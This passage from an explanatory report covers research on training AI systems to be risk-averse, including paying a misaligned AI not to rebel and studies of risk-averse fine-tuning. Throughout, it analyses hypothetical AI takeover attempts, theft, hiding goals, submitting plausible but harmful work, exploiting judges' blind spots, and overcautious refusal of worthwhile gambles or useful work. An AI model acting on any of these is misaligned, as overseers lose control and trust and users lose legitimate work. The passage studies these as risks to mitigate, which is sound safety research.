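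A designer can remove the incentive by penalizing only the spread of the difference between an action's result and the default's result. Leaving Alice's investment alone then scores 0, and canceling it scores less because it loses $20 on average and adds variance. With λ above 0.025, the assistant takes the certain $10. In the factory, restricting workers and suppliers lowers average output by 5, so no positive λ makes it worthwhile. This method requires the agent to predict how the default would have turned out under the same conditions, which is easy for a market investment but hard for most actions that affect people.

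This repair works badly when the agent's job is to reduce an existing risk. Suppose a flood that costs 100 has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and a barrier that costs 1 a year would prevent the damage. The barrier saves 4 a year on average after its own cost, but it helps only in flood years, so the difference between having it and not having it has a variance of 475. With λ = 0.1, the barrier's score is −43.5 and the agent doesn't build it. The harm penalty works better here because it ignores variation in benefits. The barrier's expected harm is 0.95, which is its cost of 1 times the 95 percent chance of no flood, so the agent builds it for any λ below about 4.2.

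## Training language models to be risk-averse

The rules described so far change how a system ranks or samples its candidate actions. A developer can also try to train the model itself to prefer safer gambles, so that the preference still applies when no outside rule constrains the choice. Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) proposes this as a backup in case an AI turns out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such an AI were risk-averse about its own resources, such as money and computing power, it would prefer a small but likely payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

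Other researchers apply risk aversion to the reward used in training. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, aims to improve a model's responses to the prompts on which it earns the least reward. This doesn't affect what the model would risk to gain resources.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), a model from economics. An agent with wealth w maximizes the expected value of

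u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where the coefficient α sets how quickly additional money loses its value to the agent. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good:

CE(X) = −(1/α)·ln E[e^(−αX)].

This is the expression that Hahami and colleagues applied to uncertain rewards, with α in place of 1/β.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through an even chance of $100 or nothing with α = 0.01 per dollar. The average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5·e^(−1) + 0.5 = 0.684, and −100·ln(0.684) is about 38. The agent therefore takes the gamble over a sure $37 but prefers a sure $39. The same formula gives very different results for small and large prizes:

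| Prize, won with probability one half | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 |
| $20 | $9.50 |
| $100 | $38 |
| $1,000 | $69 |
| $1 billion | $69 |

The agent is almost risk-neutral about a dollar, but it never values a 50% chance of winning a prize at more than $69.31, however large the prize. For small gambles, CARA works much like a variance penalty, but a CARA agent never rejects an option that can't do worse than the alternative, because more money always means more utility.

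The risk aversion is "constant" because adding the same amount to every outcome never changes the agent's choice. Such an AI would not take bigger risks as it grew richer. Trainers could also tell which of two gambles it should take without knowing how much money it had or expected to receive.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose a misaligned AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success. Success would bring it an enormous fortune, and failure would leave it with nothing. Its developers offer x dollars for cooperating, but the AI thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that they will pay. With α = 0.01, rebelling has an expected utility of almost exactly 0.5, and cooperating has an expected utility of

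0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)).

Cooperating is better if e^(−0.01x) is less than 0.01/0.51, which means x must exceed 100·ln(51), or $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, even if a successful rebellion would give the AI control of the universe. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would demand 98 percent of whatever it could gain by rebelling.

If p is the probability of payment after cooperating and q is the probability of success after rebelling, the payment must exceed

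(1/α)·ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | $70 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |

The deal can work only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion. Otherwise a larger offer can't help, because the expected utility of cooperating never exceeds the probability the AI assigns to being paid. When the condition is met, the deal costs little. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394 for an AI that discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. They recommend paying each running copy of the AI, since a copy may not care what the others receive, and paying far more than the minimum to allow for errors.

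The probabilities in this calculation are the AI's own estimates, so it tends to overestimate the rebellion plan that looks best to it (the optimizer's curse). Risk aversion does not correct this error, and it does not discourage harmful actions that put none of the AI's resources at risk.

An agent that dislikes variance may try to take control, as the previous section described. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that values paperclips but cannot predict how human behavior will affect their long-run number. A successful takeover would remove that uncertainty. In their example, though, a takeover yields only 1,000 paperclips, and offsetting the appeal of removing the uncertainty raises the payment needed for cooperation from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources. The increase is small because the uncertainty also makes a failed rebellion worse, and a rebellion is slightly more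 likely to fail than cooperation is to go unpaid. The calculation assumes that the uncertainty is the same in every outcome except a successful takeover.

### Too much risk aversion

A larger α makes rebellion even less attractive, but it can also make small thefts more attractive. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 0.1, the figures are 0.51 and 0.63, so the AI steals. The switch happens at an α of about 0.07, where $10 is worth about half as much to the AI as an unlimited fortune and stealing is nearly twice as likely to pay as cooperating.

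Making the payment more reliable also removes this temptation. The AI with α = 0.1 would cooperate if it thought it had a 99 percent chance of being paid.

Much less risk aversion could still prevent a rebellion. With α = 0.000001, the AI is nearly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so it behaves almost risk-neutrally in ordinary business. The payment needed to prevent the rebellion in the earlier example rises to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a superintelligent AI's work would be worth much more than that. Developers would therefore have a wide range of coefficients to aim for.

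### Training with real payments

One method Thornley and MacAskill suggest is to offer the AI real gambles with small prizes, reward the choices a CARA agent would make, and let the AI spend its winnings. They prefer real resources to points in a game because an AI could learn to be cautious about points while remaining willing to gamble for everything else it values.

Their second method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving out discounting, an AI that starts with nothing and earns a total reward of G receives

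−(1/α)·ln(1 − βG),

where β is a constant small enough to keep the logarithm defined. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, a reward of 0.5 earns about $60 and a reward of 1 earns about $230. On this scale, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one that a CARA agent would choose for the money. Developers could use the method without knowing the odds of any outcome, though it has no effect on risk attitudes when the total reward can take only two values.

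The match between reward and utility also means that good performance in training would not show that the AI had become risk-averse about resources. An AI that cared only about reward, and not about money, would behave the same way.

### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can afford to train only on small gambles, but a chance to seize control would be an enormous gamble. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion carries over from small gambles to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes as much as 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test question, the "cooperate" option was the gamble that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose, and the "rebel" option had a higher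 expected value.

The researchers compared several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate 1,000 worked answers that calculate the CARA choice.
- Tie training replaced 300 of these with questions in which two or three options were exactly equally good.
- Direct preference optimization used 600 pairs of answers and trained the model to favor the CARA answer over the one with the highest expected value.
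- Activation steering added a vector to the model's internal activations while it answered.

Before training, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate in 2.45 percent of questions with astronomical stakes. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to about 65 percent, tie training to 67 percent and direct preference optimization to 46 percent. Steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models but better on a Llama model. The other findings held for smaller and larger Qwen models and for the Gemma and Llama families. Training did not significantly reduce scores on a test of general knowledge.

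Much of what the model learned from prizes of $100 or less thus carried over to sums larger than the world economy. But even after tie training, it chose the risky option about a third of the time. An AI that had ten independent opportunities to rebel and declined each with a probability of 67 percent would decline all ten only about 2 percent of the time. The questions were also hypothetical. The model chose between lotteries described in a prompt and never had to decide whether to obey anyone.

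A reward model trained to recognize risk-averse reasoning preferred it to the alternative in every pair. A model can therefore learn to recognize the intended reasoning much more reliably than to act on it.

### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried describing the agent they wanted instead of showing the model solved gambles. They wrote 12 short constitutions, which are lists of first-person statements about the model's character. One statement reads "I am risk-averse, not timid" and adds that the model accepts small risks when they are clearly worthwhile. The constitutions also include the CARA formula with α = 0.01 and an instruction for the model to write out its calculations.

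They trained each constitution into a model by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher:

1. The student, which does not see the constitution, writes responses to everyday decision problems. There were 960 of these, on topics such as job offers and research budgets.
2. A copy of the original model, with the constitution in its instructions, serves as the teacher. It assigns a probability to each token of the student's response.
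3. Training adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move toward the teacher's.

None of the training problems looked like the lottery menus that Zhang and colleagues used for testing. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model with three of Zhang and colleagues' methods, which do use lottery menus. They tested all the models on the original menus and on four changed formats, in which the model had to make a choice as part of a longer task, act through a software tool, interpret probabilities given in words, or divide a budget.

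The table gives the share of CARA choices. "Character" is the best of the 12 students, and "baseline" is the best of the three comparison methods.

| Model | Menus, before training | Menus, character | Menus, baseline | Changed formats, character | Changed formats, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
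| Gemma-4-12B | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the changed formats, the two Qwen students scored 0.90 and 0.95, while the baselines for those models scored between 0.46 and 0.57. On the menus, the same students did worse than the best baseline, possibly because the menu test told models to think briefly and return only a label, whereas the changed formats left them free to calculate. When dividing a budget, the Qwen students typically wrote thousands of tokens. If this explanation is right, they learned to calculate like a CARA agent more than they learned to share its preferences, and a model that has to decide quickly might lose much of its caution.

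The comparison somewhat favors character training, because each student is the best of 12 and each baseline method had a single run. However, the researchers picked the students by their scores on the menus, not on the changed formats.

The Gemma-4-31B student was too cautious despite its high average score of 0.75. It made the CARA choice every time in three of the changed formats, but never put anything into the gamble in the budget questions. In a separate test, which the average leaves out, it declined all 64 favorable gambles that a CARA agent would accept. It usually answered without calculating. An agent that refused every gamble would produce the same pattern.

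Constitutions written as statements about what the model is worked better on all four models than instructions about what to do in certain situations, and adding worked examples usually lowered the scores. The amount of training mattered more than the wording. The Gemma models hardly changed until they had trained on about 2 million tokens of their own responses, and then improved sharply.

Character training also strengthened a preference for immediate reward. Averaged over the 12 students, the share of answers expressing this preference changed as follows:

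| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% |

Part of the rise in the Qwen models may come from distillation itself. A constitution about the curator of a small mineral museum, which said nothing about risk, raised the figure for Qwen3.8-27B to 53 percent but had little effect on the Gemma models. The side effect matters because some deals with AIs would rely on payments made years later, and an AI that strongly prefers immediate reward would value those payments less.

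### How cautious current models are

Developers already train models on documents that describe the character and behavior they want, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Thornley and MacAskill say these documents are meant, roughly, to make models follow instructions within constraints, and suggest that companies add risk aversion about resources as a further goal.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent at the lowest stakes, where gambles were worth $10 on average, and roughly 15 percent at $10 million. GPT 5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8 percent over the same range. Because Google's Gemini behaves much like Claude, these figures show no special effect from Claude's constitution.

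At low stakes, these attitudes are close to the proposed target. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would also give up 5 percent of the expected value of an even chance of $20. But it would accept $70 in place of an even chance of $20 million. Current models become more cautious as stakes rise, but not nearly enough to prefer a few hundred dollars to a chance at a very large sum.

Ordinary safety training may already make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2 to 8 percent. The effect persisted even under prompts meant to counter it, and also influenced the models' economic forecasts. The researchers warn that it can discourage worthwhile risks. Thornley and MacAskill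 want the AI to be cautious only with its own resources, but these results suggest that caution may be hard to confine in this way.

### AIs that expect to win

A sufficiently powerful AI might be almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. Raising the payment can't solve this problem if the AI doubts that it will be paid. An AI certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 percent. But an AI that thought its developers were only 99 percent likely to pay would rebel at any chance of success above 99 percent, however much they offered.

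The approach therefore works only to the extent that the AI trusts it will be paid, and Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge several obstacles to that trust. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, they and their users often make fake offers, and society may change so much that old promises no longer hold. Small payments help because developers can build a long record of making them. Companies could also adopt honesty policies, set up legally binding trusts, or reserve a channel in which they never make fake offers.

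Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal doesn't work for an AI that is nearly sure of winning. They reply that weaker AIs will come first, including the same AI at an earlier stage of training, and that developers can pay these to reveal their goals and help with safety research. The proposal therefore gives developers time and help, and its value depends on whether they finish the necessary research before they build an AI that no longer needs the deal.

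### Fewer early warnings

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a rebellion with a small chance of success. If it failed, people would have clear evidence of the danger while they could still respond. A risk-averse AI would wait, and might act only when it was strong enough to win.

But relying on warnings of this kind is dangerous. If ten AIs each attempted a rebellion with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 10 percent. Thornley and MacAskill propose the safer test of giving an AI a modest sum to spend as it likes, subject to some vetting. An AI that bought paperclips would reveal a goal its developers had not intended, and they could then study it.

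Strange purchases in a laboratory would probably alarm the public and governments less than a foiled takeover. Developers might also respond to the evidence by discarding every model that accepted a deal and training until one refused, which could select a model that was better at hiding its goals. The test also fails if risk-averse training produces an AI too wary to accept deals. This is a realistic concern because the Gemma-4-31B student turned down every favorable gamble in one test.

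### Work that is hard to check

Payment works best when developers can tell whether the AI has done the job. Suppose developers could verify the solution to a safety problem, and solving it would lower an AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe in return, while a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would do it for about $2. But if developers can't distinguish good safety research from bad, the AI can submit plausible but harmful work and still get paid.

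Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing samples of the work, having another AI criticize it, or paying only once people can judge it properly. With a five-year delay and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the $394 payment rises to about $633. These schemes work if the AI thinks that payment for good work is more likely than either rebelling successfully or being paid for bad work. But they still reward the AI for what later judges approve, which is a proxy score, so the AI has a reason to exploit any consistent blind spot the judges have.

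Risk aversion could also make an AI refuse useful work. With α = 0.01, it would turn down an almost certain gain of any size to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximizing human welfare. An AI equally averse to losses of welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster, or do something drastic to eliminate the risk.

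They compare AIs that care mainly about following instructions to traders at a hedge fund. Traders are usually cautious with their own money, but a well-designed bonus can lead them to take reasonable risks with the fund's. The constitutions that Dhoot and colleagues wrote make the same distinction, telling the model to follow a user's risk preferences when handling the user's money. However, Zhang and colleagues found that risk aversion trained on the model's own money partly carried over to decisions about a user's money and about saving lives. They counted this as successful generalization, but it would be a drawback for a user who wants the highest expected return or a hospital that wants to save the most patients.
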